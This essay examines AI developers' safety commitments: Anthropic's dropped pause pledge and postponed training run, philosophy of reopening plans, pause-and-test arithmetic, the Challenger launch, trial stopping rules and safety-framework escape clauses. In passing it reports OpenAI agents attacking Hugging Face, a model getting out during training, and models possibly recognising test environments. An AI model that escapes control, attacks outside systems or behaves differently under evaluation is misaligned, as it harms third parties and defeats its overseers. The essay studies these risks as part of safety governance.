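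METR had come close to the same conclusion in a different way. In August, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version of Anthropic's report and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations were inclined to think it had not. In a separate study, described in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

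Under the current policy, reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans ambitious security research, central records of all its critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and Risk Reports with outside review. It also planned to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of people it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, at least for its biological weapons classifiers. This suggests that nonbinding goals can motivate the company, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

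The old policy would have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards before reaching a threshold of this kind, or else pause. Version 3.0 took its working definition of the threshold from AI R&D-5, the higher of the two research thresholds it replaced, although Anthropic has since reworded the definition. Nobody can say whether Anthropic would have had to stop in November, because it never finished defining the safeguards for its higher levels. But Anthropic reached the threshold less than nine months after withdrawing the pledge, so the pledge might soon have mattered.

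### The postponed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the decision was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment before it began. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the delay will continue if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January.

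Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will also not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable.

The threshold does not seem to have caused the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a recent decision to delay pre-training by more than a month. That was two weeks before Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, though by early November it was warning investors that this might happen soon.

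Defenders of version 3.0 can take some encouragement from this. Anthropic delayed a frontier model for safety reasons when no published rule required it to, as Karnofsky's side would expect of a company that had dropped an unworkable rule but kept the concern behind it. Anthropic was also already holding back an earlier model, Mythos, when it withdrew its promise to pause. It held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei says it probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result.

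The delay also weakens Anthropic's argument for withdrawing the promise. If a developer that slows down alone makes the world less safe, Anthropic should not have delayed without its rivals. Amodei could reply that six weeks is short enough to keep Anthropic near the front. He calls the delay substantial, because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers is seldom longer than six to 12 months. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12–23% of the lead over China. If Chinese developers kept to their present pace, Anthropic could take four such delays without losing all of even a six-month lead. It could therefore have kept a commitment to pause for a limited time.

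The delay was also relatively easy to accept, whereas the old policy could have required Anthropic to stop at a much worse time. Anthropic had not started the run it postponed, so it had no nearly finished model to abandon, and it could presumably use some of the computing capacity for other work. It also had new models to sell, released on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the delay may have had little to do with this, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day and funds that track them had to buy the shares.

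Outsiders cannot easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough for training to begin. Anthropic's claim that it moved the date is more credible because it appears in the prospectus, and a company can be liable for false statements to investors. Independent evaluators inside the company could confirm when training begins and what had improved by then, if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

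Amodei has also partly answered another of Williams and Freund's criticisms. They argued in the spring that if collective action was the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. His essay proposes a law that would require safety assessments and independent testing, and stop companies from training or deploying models past certain thresholds unless the models' safety had improved to match. Such a law would restore much of the commitment Anthropic withdrew and apply it to the company's American rivals too.

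Meanwhile, Anthropic has begun making promises that resemble the old one. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that on the company's first day of trading, Amodei said it would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He made no exception for what competitors do. In an essay eleven days later, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

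In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice that this had happened and then stop. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic at least tried to specify what evidence would require a pause. In his new promises, Amodei does not specify what would count as enough confidence, or what result would convince him that Anthropic could not build AI safely.

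## When to reopen a settled decision

A company usually needs much less evidence to justify reconsidering a plan than to justify changing it. Anthropic did both with its pledge to pause, which it reconsidered and then withdrew. For the hypothetical developer, one failed test might be a good reason to hold a meeting about the spring release, even if the right decision is still to go ahead. But reconsidering takes time and disrupts other work, and a company that did it after every piece of bad news would finish very little.

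### Why plans are worth leaving alone

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people make plans instead of deciding each thing as it comes up. They have limited time to think, so they do some of their thinking in advance. They also need to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. If Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, his wife can arrange to meet him, and he can fit in a visit to a friend before he leaves for the airport. He would lose both benefits if he kept reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday.

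Bratman thinks people should normally leave their plans alone, sometimes even after learning something relevant. Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, which gives no reason to act once the view it was based on turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison can hide how much reopening a plan disrupts. Other plans come to depend on it, so someone who reconsiders a flight also has to reconsider the visit and the lift home.

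Someone who learns that they cannot carry out a plan must reconsider it at once. They have no reason to reconsider if they only learn of another argument for the plan. Many cases fall in between. For example, someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert may find that the tickets cost more than expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. In Bratman's view, reconsidering is worthwhile only if the benefits of switching would outweigh the time and effort of working out what to do instead.

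Much of the news a developer gets during a training run doesn't justify reopening the plan. If electricity becomes more expensive or somebody publishes a slightly better training method, the developer might have designed a different run had it known, but redesigning it in the fifth month would probably cost more than it saved. The testers' result is more serious. The developer planned to release the model in spring behind a working classifier, and it can't carry out that plan if its engineers can't repair the classifier by then. The engineers don't yet know whether they can, but reconsidering the plan is still clearly worthwhile, because a mistake could kill people and reconsidering would take only a few days of meetings.

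People rarely have time to weigh whether to reconsider a plan, so they rely on habits. Bratman judges a habit by its long-run results, so someone can reasonably stick to a plan he would have dropped if he had stopped to think. J. J. C. Smart had objected to similar arguments about moral rules. He argued that if we follow a rule only because it usually has good results, it is "superstitious rule-worship" to follow it when breaking it would plainly be better. Bratman replies that a person must reconsider when it is obvious to him that changing course would be worth the trouble, unless he has a special reason to distrust his own judgment.

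An AI developer often has such a reason. An executive who thinks a promise to delay has obviously become pointless may also stand to earn a lot if the company drops it.

Bratman adds that we are more willing to make plans with people who do not reconsider them lightly. If a friend often rethinks lunch appointments, we are less inclined to keep the time free, even if she usually turns up. Customers and staff may likewise rely less on a safety commitment that a company often reopens, even if the company has never broken it.

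### When refusing to reconsider is reasonable

Richard Holton, another philosopher, focuses on cases where people have reason to distrust their later judgment. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat inclinations the person fears having later. Someone who plans to eat at one restaurant and changes her mind on a whim is fickle, but someone who resolves to give up smoking and then accepts a cigarette is weak-willed if dropping the resolution was unreasonable. Dropping a resolution is sometimes sensible. For example, a person who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, should drink if her thirst becomes far worse than she imagined.

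Temptation can change beliefs as well as desires. According to an abstract in Holton's *Bibliography*, tempted people revise their beliefs in ways that are not necessarily irrational. The smoker may come to think that one more cigarette will do her no harm, and she may be right about that one. If she refuses it anyway, she seems to be acting against her own judgment. Holton answers that she can reasonably decline to reopen the question, so she never forms the new judgment.

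Holton's lecture notes, *Strength of Will* (2009), argue that it is irrational to reconsider a plan, conclude that you should change it, and then carry on as before, but that it need not be irrational to refuse to reconsider, even if you would have changed your mind. Holton imagines that you are defending a ship against an attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc. You could work out the attacker's exact position and fire one missile, but you expect more attacks and need the time, so you plan to fire a barrage across the whole arc. You are right to skip the further calculation, even though it would show you how to defend the ship with a single missile.

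Critics may suspect that Holton is creating reasons out of nothing, since intending to do something doesn't by itself make it sensible. The smoker apparently has a reason to refuse this morning's cigarette because she resolved to stop today, and she would have no such reason if she had resolved to stop next week. Holton replies that the resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question when a craving prompts her to. If she reopens it anyway, the resolution becomes one consideration among many and may not be decisive.

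Suppose a developer's executives meet to discuss whether to keep the company's promise to delay, with a nearly finished model and a sales forecast in front of them. The promise has already lost much of its protection, because the executives can now decide that other reasons outweigh it. A developer that wants to keep its promise should therefore be careful about what it accepts as grounds for holding that meeting.

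An undermined premise can be a good reason to reopen a decision. Holton notes that someone who drops a resolution because she has become convinced that its premise is false is not weak-willed, even if the conviction is unreasonable. He makes an exception if the conviction is a rationalisation triggered by the desires the resolution was supposed to defeat. An executive who argues that a commitment has lost its basis may not know whether she is rationalising, but her colleagues can check whether she recorded the doubt before the release approached.

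Another test, which Bratman proposed and Holton discusses in his notes, is whether, at the end of the plan, you would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having dropped it. Holton's counterexample is Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and promises himself to whichever woman he is with. He should clearly commit to one of them, but a contented man would regret neither choice and a discontented man would regret both, so the test fails to support that commitment.

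The test also works poorly for safety commitments. Managers may regret a delay that guarded against a real risk if the harm never happened. If they had released the same model and been lucky, they might be glad they did.

Bratman and Holton write mainly about individuals. Zhao (2024) applies Holton's account to legislatures and argues that courts should prefer to read an enactment as consistent with a commitment than as weak-willed. A developer's staff could read ambiguous instructions the same way. If a memo about shipping in March leaves out the condition that safeguards must work first, staff should assume the condition still applies.

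An organisation can also keep collecting evidence about a decision without reopening it, whereas the smoker may have to stop thinking about cigarettes to keep the question closed. The developer's testers, for example, can go on attacking the classifier while its managers leave the release date alone.

### Bold and cautious agents

Computer scientists have studied how firmly an agent should keep to its plans. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes a reasoning system in which an artificial agent's plans limit how much further thinking it has to do. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) uses simulations to compare agents with different degrees of commitment.

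Each agent moved around a grid, avoiding obstacles and scoring points by reaching holes that appeared at random and disappeared after a while. Kinny and Georgeff measured an agent's effectiveness by dividing its score by the total it could have earned from all the holes that appeared. A bold agent completed its whole plan before making a new one, while a cautious agent replanned after every step. The researchers varied how fast the grid changed relative to the agent's speed and how long the agent took to plan.

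Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because their plans usually stayed good while cautious agents spent time replanning when they could have been moving. When the world changed fast, cautious agents could do better, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared and ignored nearer ones that had opened. If replanning took no time, cautious agents lost nothing by it. The longer replanning took, the faster the world had to change before caution was worthwhile. Kinny and Georgeff also found that bold agents did better if they replanned when the hole they were heading for disappeared.

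The game leaves out much of what makes an AI developer's decision difficult. A wasted journey across the grid harms nobody. The game's agents could also see when a hole had vanished, whereas OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the best policy for a developer also depends on how fast things change and how much effort replanning takes, and we can apply this to how often to review a training run.

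Suppose each review costs $2 million, a premise the plan depends on has a 2% chance of failing in any week, and each week of training after it fails wastes $50 million. If reviews are T weeks apart, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 weeks on average, so reviews and wasted training together cost the developer about 2/T + 0.02 × 50 × T/2 million dollars a week. This total is lowest, at $2 million a week, when reviews are two weeks apart. It rises to $2.5 million with weekly reviews and $4.25 million with reviews every eight weeks. If premises failed four times as often, the developer should review them every week. If each review cost four times as much, it should review them every four weeks.

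The developer should therefore review different premises on different schedules. A model's capabilities may change within weeks of training, so the developer should check often whether its classifier still works. It can wait much longer between checks on whether customers want the model. Danger to outsiders is also a reason to review more often, because it makes an unnoticed failure worse.

An alert that takes little effort to run can replace some reviews, as it did for the agents that replanned when their hole disappeared. The developer doesn't need to debate the release every week if testers will tell its managers as soon as they get past the classifier. This works only if the alert is reliable and reaches someone who understands it, which was a problem for OpenAI in September 2026.

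### What a pause is worth

Reconsidering is more useful if the developer can first find out whether its fears are justified. In the example with $300 million left to spend, one failed test lowers the chance that the safeguards hold to 69%, or 69.23% before rounding. Suppose the developer could pause and run a test that settles the question. In millions of dollars:

- If the developer finishes without the test, it gains 2,000 − 300 = 1,700 when the safeguards hold and loses 500 + 300 = 800 when they fail. Its average gain is 0.6923 × 1,700 − 0.3077 × 800 = 931.
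- If it tests first, it finishes only when the safeguards hold. Its average gain is 0.6923 × 1,700 = 1,177.
- The test is therefore worth up to 1,177 − 931 = 246 to the developer.
- Counting harm to others, a failure costs 3,000 + 300 = 3,300. The average gain from finishing without the test falls to 0.6923 × 1,700 − 0.3077 × 3,300 = 162, and the test is worth up to 1,177 − 162 = 1,015.

These are upper limits because the pause and the test also have costs. If each week of delay cost $25 million, the developer could wait almost ten weeks for the result before the delay cost more than the test was worth. If the developer also counted harm to others, it could wait about 40 weeks.

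A conclusive test is worth most when the decision is close. The table gives its value at other levels of confidence.

| Failed tests so far | Probability that safeguards hold | Value of a conclusive test to the developer ($ million) | Value counting harm to others ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80 | 330 |
| 1 | 69% | 246 | 1,015 |
| 2 | 36% | 512 | 612 |
| 3 | 12% | 210 | 210 |

After three failures, the developer should stop even if it considers only its own profits. The test is then useful only because it might show that the safeguards work after all, so harm to others no longer affects the test's value.

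The developer may be able to test without halting training. If it keeps training during the test and releases the model only if the safeguards hold, its average gain is 0.6923 × 2,000 − 300 = $1,085 million. Halting the run during the test raises the average to $1,177 million, because the developer saves the remaining $300 million if the result is bad. The halt therefore adds $92 million, and most of the benefit comes from holding back the release. If a halt would cost more than $92 million and training is safe, the developer should let the run continue. Continuing would have been a mistake for OpenAI in September, when a model got out during training.

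Most real tests are less informative. Suppose the developer can only run another independent test of the kind it has already used, which unsound safeguards fail 80% of the time and sound ones 20%. A pass would raise its confidence that the safeguards are sound from 69% to 90%, and a failure would lower it to 36%. Even at 36%, the developer expects to gain $100 million by finishing, so the test is worth nothing to it because it would finish whatever the result.

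If harm to others is counted, the developer should stop when the safeguards fail again, which avoids an expected loss of $1,500 million. The chance of a failure is 38%, so the test is worth about $577 million. A company that considered only its own finances would be right to call the test a waste of money, even though it would be very valuable to society as a whole.

Two more independent tests would be worth about $110 million to the developer, because failing both would lower its confidence to 12% and lead it to stop.

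Even a poor test can be worthwhile when other people's safety is at stake. If unsound safeguards failed the test 60% of the time and sound ones 40%, one failure would lower the developer's confidence that its safeguards are sound from 69% to 60%. The developer needs 66% confidence to proceed once it counts harm to others, so the test would be worth about $138 million.

A pause is worthwhile only if it might change what the developer does. A test result or a repair could change that, though these figures leave out repairs. If no test result would change the managers' minds and the engineers have nothing to fix, the pause only delays the release.

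### Whether caution should need less evidence

Many people think a developer should need less evidence to move towards caution, such as by delaying a release, than to move towards risk, such as by dropping a promise to delay. Unequal stakes justify part of this difference without any special rule. Including harm to others, wrongly finishing the model costs $3.3 billion and wrongly cancelling it costs $1.7 billion. The developer should therefore stop if it is less than 66% confident that the safeguards would hold, even though at 60% they probably would.

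Another reason to reopen a decision is that some of its consequences may be irreversible. A developer that waits can usually release the model later, but it cannot undo an attack that the model made possible or recover weights that somebody has copied. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. At 69% confidence, finishing is slightly better on average than cancelling, even counting harm to others. But if a conclusive test is available at a modest cost, pausing to run it is much better than either, so a manager who compares only finishing and cancelling will miss the best option.

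The people making the decision may also be biased. In Arkes and Blumer's aircraft study, those who had already invested estimated the chance of success seven points higher than the others did. If the developer's 69% were inflated by the same amount, the true figure would be about 62%, and finishing would cost society roughly $200 million on average. The developer should correct for this bias, but only once. If testers lower the estimate, managers raise the threshold and the board adds a margin, all to correct for the same bias, the company may cancel a model it should release.

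Caution also harms people. Suppose the model would speed up medical research and other work worth $5 billion to its users beyond what they pay. The threshold for finishing then falls from 66% to 33%, and the developer would need more evidence to justify cancelling than to justify going ahead. Nobody can identify the people who would have been cured sooner, but they lose as much as people harmed by an accident. This is a strong objection to cancelling a useful model, but a weaker one to pausing it, because a pause postpones most of the benefits without destroying them.

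A pause may still lose the developer a lead it cannot regain. Suppose waiting for the conclusive test would cost it $1 billion of business. Testing first would bring it 0.6923 × $700 million = $485 million on average, compared with $931 million from finishing now, so it would prefer not to wait. When harm to others is counted, finishing now brings only $162 million, and waiting is still better by $323 million, or by more if competitors pick up the lost business.

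Losing a lead would be a stronger argument if the company that overtook the developer were much more careless, as Anthropic feared when it withdrew its pledge. But the developer would need evidence about that particular competitor.

A strict rule in favour of caution could also make developers promise less. Suppose one failed test cancels a release, and sound safeguards fail each test 20% of the time. If a developer with sound safeguards runs ten independent tests, it has an 89% chance of having to cancel. It would do better to run fewer tests or to adopt no such rule. Karnofsky described a similar problem with Anthropic's old policy, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. If developers can tighten their commitments but never loosen them, they also have a reason to keep those commitments vague from the start.

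This objection is decisive against a rule that treats one failure as proof. It is much weaker against a rule that responds to one failure with a short pause and a better test, because a false alarm then delays the release by days or weeks instead of preventing it. The argument for requiring less evidence is therefore strongest when the choice is whether to reopen a decision and pause. For a permanent cancellation, the developer should count the lost benefits in full and follow the ordinary calculation.

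Loosening a commitment to hold back deserves more suspicion than tightening it, mainly because the developer usually profits from loosening it. A change that weakened the commitment but cost the developer money would deserve less suspicion. If the developer wanted to replace an expensive but useless test with a better one that cost even more, for example, its commercial interest would give outsiders no reason to doubt its motives.

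### Burden of proof and the Challenger launch

Sometimes a company has to decide before the evidence is clear, and the result depends on who has to prove their case. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because they feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. The seals had leaked worst on the coldest previous launch, at 53°F. The engineers recommended against launching below that temperature, and the forecast was much colder.

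NASA managers challenged the Thiokol engineers' reasoning. Seals had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so the engineers could not show that cold caused the leaks. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that the pre-launch meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. Contractors normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that evening the engineers had to show that it was not. They couldn't, because no shuttle had flown in such cold, and the launch went ahead. Under the usual rule, the same lack of evidence would have delayed it, because NASA could not have shown that the seals would work either.

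The burden of proof can also affect which evidence people look for. The discussion that night focused on flights with damaged seals. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found a much clearer pattern. Seals were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Managers who had to prove that a cold launch was safe would have had more reason to make that comparison.

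To see the effect on the hypothetical developer, we can apply two opposite rules to the same test results. One lets the developer stop only if it is at least 90% sure that its safeguards are broken, and the other lets it go ahead only if it is at least 90% sure that they hold. The last column shows whether finishing or stopping is better once harm to others counts.

| Failed tests | Probability that safeguards hold | Stop only on proof of danger | Go ahead only on proof of safety | Better choice on average |
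|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 1 | 69% | Go ahead | Stop | Go ahead, narrowly |
| 2 | 36% | Go ahead | Stop | Stop |
| 3 | 12% | Go ahead | Stop | Stop |

After three failures, the developer is 88% sure that its safeguards are broken, yet the rule that requires proof of danger still allows it to release the model. Under the rule that requires proof of safety, the developer also makes a mistake, by stopping the release after one failure. That mistake costs $162 million on average, compared with about $2.7 billion for going ahead after three failures.

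The result depends on the standard of proof. If the developer had to be 99.9% sure that its safeguards held, it might never release anything. We can't infer from Challenger where to set the standard, because it is one launch that ended in disaster, and engineers have probably opposed other launches that would have been safe. But it shows that managers can reverse the burden of proof in a single meeting without changing any written rule. The same could happen at an AI developer if its policy required evidence that the safeguards worked, but a manager asked the testers to prove that real users would get past them.

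### Conditions for reopening a decision

The table lists the conditions these arguments support and marks the disputed ones.

| Situation | What the developer should do | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| It can no longer do what it planned | Reconsider at once | No |
| New evidence undermines a load-bearing premise | Reconsider if a better choice could be worth more than the cost of finding it | Not in principle, though people may disagree about the costs |
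| The only new thing is a temptation that it expected | Leave the commitment closed | Yes |
| There is a credible sign of grave, irreversible harm, but the safeguards probably still hold | Reopen a commitment to proceed, and pause if a test or repair could change the decision | Yes |
| It wants to drop a commitment to hold back, and would profit from doing so | Ask for stronger evidence, preferably from someone with nothing to gain | Yes |
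| The evidence is still unclear at the deadline | Make those who want to go ahead show that it is safe enough | Yes |

Bratman and Holton could disagree about whether a company facing a temptation it expected should reconsider its decision. Bratman would have the company reconsider if the benefit were obvious and it had no reason to distrust its judgment, while Holton's account gives it more freedom not to. For a developer under commercial pressure, the two views usually lead to the same advice, because the pressure is a reason to distrust its own judgment. The advice could differ if an executive with nothing to gain pointed out that a promise to delay had become plainly useless. The company should listen to her, since her objection does not come from the temptation that the promise was meant to guard against.

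People who disagree about whether signs of danger justify a pause mostly disagree about the size of the stakes. Someone who expects enormous benefits from the model, or an unrecoverable loss from delay, can reasonably demand stronger evidence before pausing. But they should also weigh harm to others and explain why a short test would not be worth the wait.

Demanding stronger evidence before dropping a commitment to hold back can keep a company bound to a bad promise. The risk is smaller if the company can get an independent review quickly, and larger if nobody outside it understands the problem well enough to judge. Requiring those who want to go ahead to prove their case carries a similar risk, because a high enough standard would block every release. The company could reduce that risk by deciding, before it knows the test results, how sure it needs to be.

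## Conditions for stopping written in advance

A company has less to argue about after seeing test results if it decided beforehand how sure it needed to be. It can write that decision down as a trigger, which is an observable condition, set in advance, under which it must stop, delay or review the plan. Signposts in RAND's planning method indicate that an assumption is failing, and a trigger also specifies what the company must do in response.

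A complete trigger has a measurement, a threshold, a required action and a condition for restarting. For its spring release, the hypothetical developer might have outside testers spend 40 hours attacking the release version of its classifier. If they obtained one answer that an independent biologist judged useful for making a weapon, the developer would withdraw the release date. It would set a new date only after its engineers had repaired the classifier and a different team had attacked it for another 40 hours without getting past it.

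If the rule left out any of these parts, managers under pressure could exploit the gap. They could test a stricter version than the one on sale, call the dangerous answer an isolated case, hold a meeting instead of stopping, or resume as soon as the engineers reported a fix.

Some published policies list warning signs without requiring the developer to act on them. xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, lists events that could lead it to re-evaluate a model. One is having reason to believe that the basis for considering the risks acceptable has materially changed, which is close to a premise being undermined. But under the framework, xAI only "may" run evaluations at such points, and it may shut down a system that is making serious harm more likely. xAI could do both without a framework, so neither provision is a trigger.

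If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* points out that this threshold was theoretical until Astra reached it in September 2026. The trigger led OpenAI to slow Astra's development. But the April 2025 framework had not defined the standard for restarting, so OpenAI still had to define it when it already had a possibly Critical model.

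A stopping condition can also be met too late. Under one of OpenAI's two definitions, self-improvement becomes Critical when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace before the condition was met. The other definition, a superhuman research-scientist agent, could apply sooner but is harder to measure.

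### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have used stopping rules for decades. A trial comparing a drug with a placebo can run for years, and researchers want to end it early if the drug clearly works or clearly does harm. They therefore conduct interim analyses, in which they examine the results at planned points during the trial.

Examining a clinical trial's results repeatedly makes false findings more likely. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference between two treatments that are equally good. If they apply that standard at each of five evenly spaced analyses and stop at the first apparent difference, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%.

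In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a stopping boundary that keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. The trial stops at analysis k of five if the difference between the groups, divided by its standard error, exceeds 2.04 × √(5/k). Suppose a trial has 500 patients in each group, about half of all patients relapse, and researchers analyze the results after every 100 patients per group. They would stop at any analysis where one group has had about 32 more relapses than the other.

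| Patients in each group | Boundary (standard errors) | Difference in relapse rate needed to stop | How often chance alone would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.56 | 32 percentage points | 0.0005% |
| 200 | 3.23 | 16 points | 0.13% |
| 300 | 2.63 | 11 points | 0.8% |
| 400 | 2.28 | 8 points | 2.3% |
| 500 | 2.04 | 6 points | 4.1% |

The researchers running a large trial usually don't see these comparisons while it is under way. A separate data monitoring board of doctors and statisticians sees them and recommends whether to continue. The board can depart from the boundary for good reason. The trial's sponsor normally makes the final decision, but it would be expected to give a strong justification for overruling the board.

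Doctors were giving heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the premise that this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped using two of these drugs because that premise had failed. In 1989, after stopping both drugs, the investigators reported 56 deaths among 730 patients who had taken one of them and 22 among 725 who had taken a placebo.

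An AI developer can borrow some of this. In the earlier example, a developer with sound safeguards would have an 89% chance of cancelling its release over ten tests if it cancelled after any failure. Suppose it instead commits to running all ten tests and cancelling only if at least five fail. It would then have a 3% chance of cancelling if its safeguards were sound and a more than 99% chance if they were unsound.

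### Where the analogy with AI fails

These figures assume that the tests are independent. Patients' relapses in a drug trial are normally largely independent, but AI tests often share an environment that the model may recognise. Earlier AI results may also no longer apply, because the model changes during training and its engineers change the safeguards, while a drug stays the same throughout a trial.

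Researchers running a trial can count the deaths or relapses they are trying to prevent. An AI developer cannot wait for a biological attack, so it relies on substitutes such as knowledge tests. Substitutes can mislead, as they did with the heart drugs, which suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary would also be a poor rule for stopping because of danger. It requires the strongest evidence at the start, which suits a trial that might otherwise declare a drug effective too soon. A developer has good reason to require less evidence early in a training run, when stopping wastes less money. Trial monitoring boards often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

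The largest difference is that AI developers rarely have anything like a monitoring board, and OpenAI had none when it restarted training in 2026. Copying the statistics without the separate board would leave out the part that protects against a biased judge.

### Paying to break a rule

No rule can cover every situation, so a commitment may include an escape clause that says when its maker may depart from it. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann analysed such clauses in a model of central banking. A government appoints a central banker who is more opposed to inflation than it is, and can override her but incurs a penalty for doing so. Without a penalty, nobody would believe in her independence, but if the government could never override her, she could keep to her policy through a severe economic shock and do great damage. Lohmann showed that the best penalty lies between these extremes.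 In ordinary times the banker does as she thinks right, and in a severe shock she gives way just enough that the government has no reason to override her.

In the earlier example, a delay usually costs the developer $200 million in lost sales, but $600 million in a close race. If it had to pay $400 million to break its promise to delay, it would keep the promise except in a close race.

In Lohmann's model, the government overrides the central banker when a shock is bad for the country. The developer accepts a penalty to escape its promise when a delay is bad for the developer, which may have little to do with whether the delay makes the world more dangerous, so it may break the promise when it shouldn't. A better escape clause would be easy to use for a good reason and hard to use for a bad one.

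### METR's clause and competitor clauses

METR tried to do this in its original proposal for safety frameworks by requiring candour. Karnofsky (2026) reproduces the wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under this clause, a developer may continue despite its own limits if it believes that other developers' continued scaling poses unacceptable risks and it has exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its scaling "is no longer safe". It should also keep working with governments to limit everyone's scaling, including its own.

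A company facing a real emergency might be glad to tell governments this, because they could help. A company that only wanted to sell its model would find the admission embarrassing and might attract regulators or frighten customers by making it. Such a clause works only if somebody reacts, and Karnofsky expects that nobody would be concerned or do anything if a developer used an escape clause in a political climate like that of early 2026. If he is right, the admission does the developer very little harm, and competitors learn that they can drop inconvenient commitments.

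OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a different clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework was looser and said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so its current terms may differ.

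| Clause | When the developer may depart from its limits | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Others' scaling poses unacceptable risks, and the developer has exhausted other ways to prevent them | Tell employees, the board and state authorities that its scaling is no longer safe |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective |
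| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar measures | The clause set no comparable procedure |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No clause needed, since it no longer promises to pause | If it proceeds with high-risk systems, explain in a Risk Report how it compares with competitors and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation |

Of the three developers' terms, OpenAI's clause has the strictest condition for when it applies, because a competitor must have already released something, not just be expected to. But a developer that invokes METR's clause has to admit danger, whereas OpenAI would announce an adjustment and say, based on its own judgment, that the adjustment adds little risk.

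Judging each developer's added risk separately can miss the combined risk, even if everyone is honest. In the earlier example, five developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If only an increase of more than 1.5 points counted as meaningful, all five could pass and together add five points.

The clause may not last in its current form. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level.

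### Results that prove neither low nor high risk

A trigger with a single threshold depends on a test that puts a model clearly on one side of it. Anthropic's tests for biological risk did not, and the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough to persuade governments.

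Weak tests can leave a developer in this grey zone for a long time. Suppose a test gives an alarming result 60% of the time if a model is dangerous and 40% of the time if it isn't. To go from 10% to 90% confidence that the model is dangerous, the developer needs 11 more alarming results than reassuring ones. Even if the model is dangerous, that takes about 55 independent tests on average. With a better test, which gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 20% if it isn't, it takes about seven. A developer that can run one weak test a week will probably have trained another model before it finishes testing this one.

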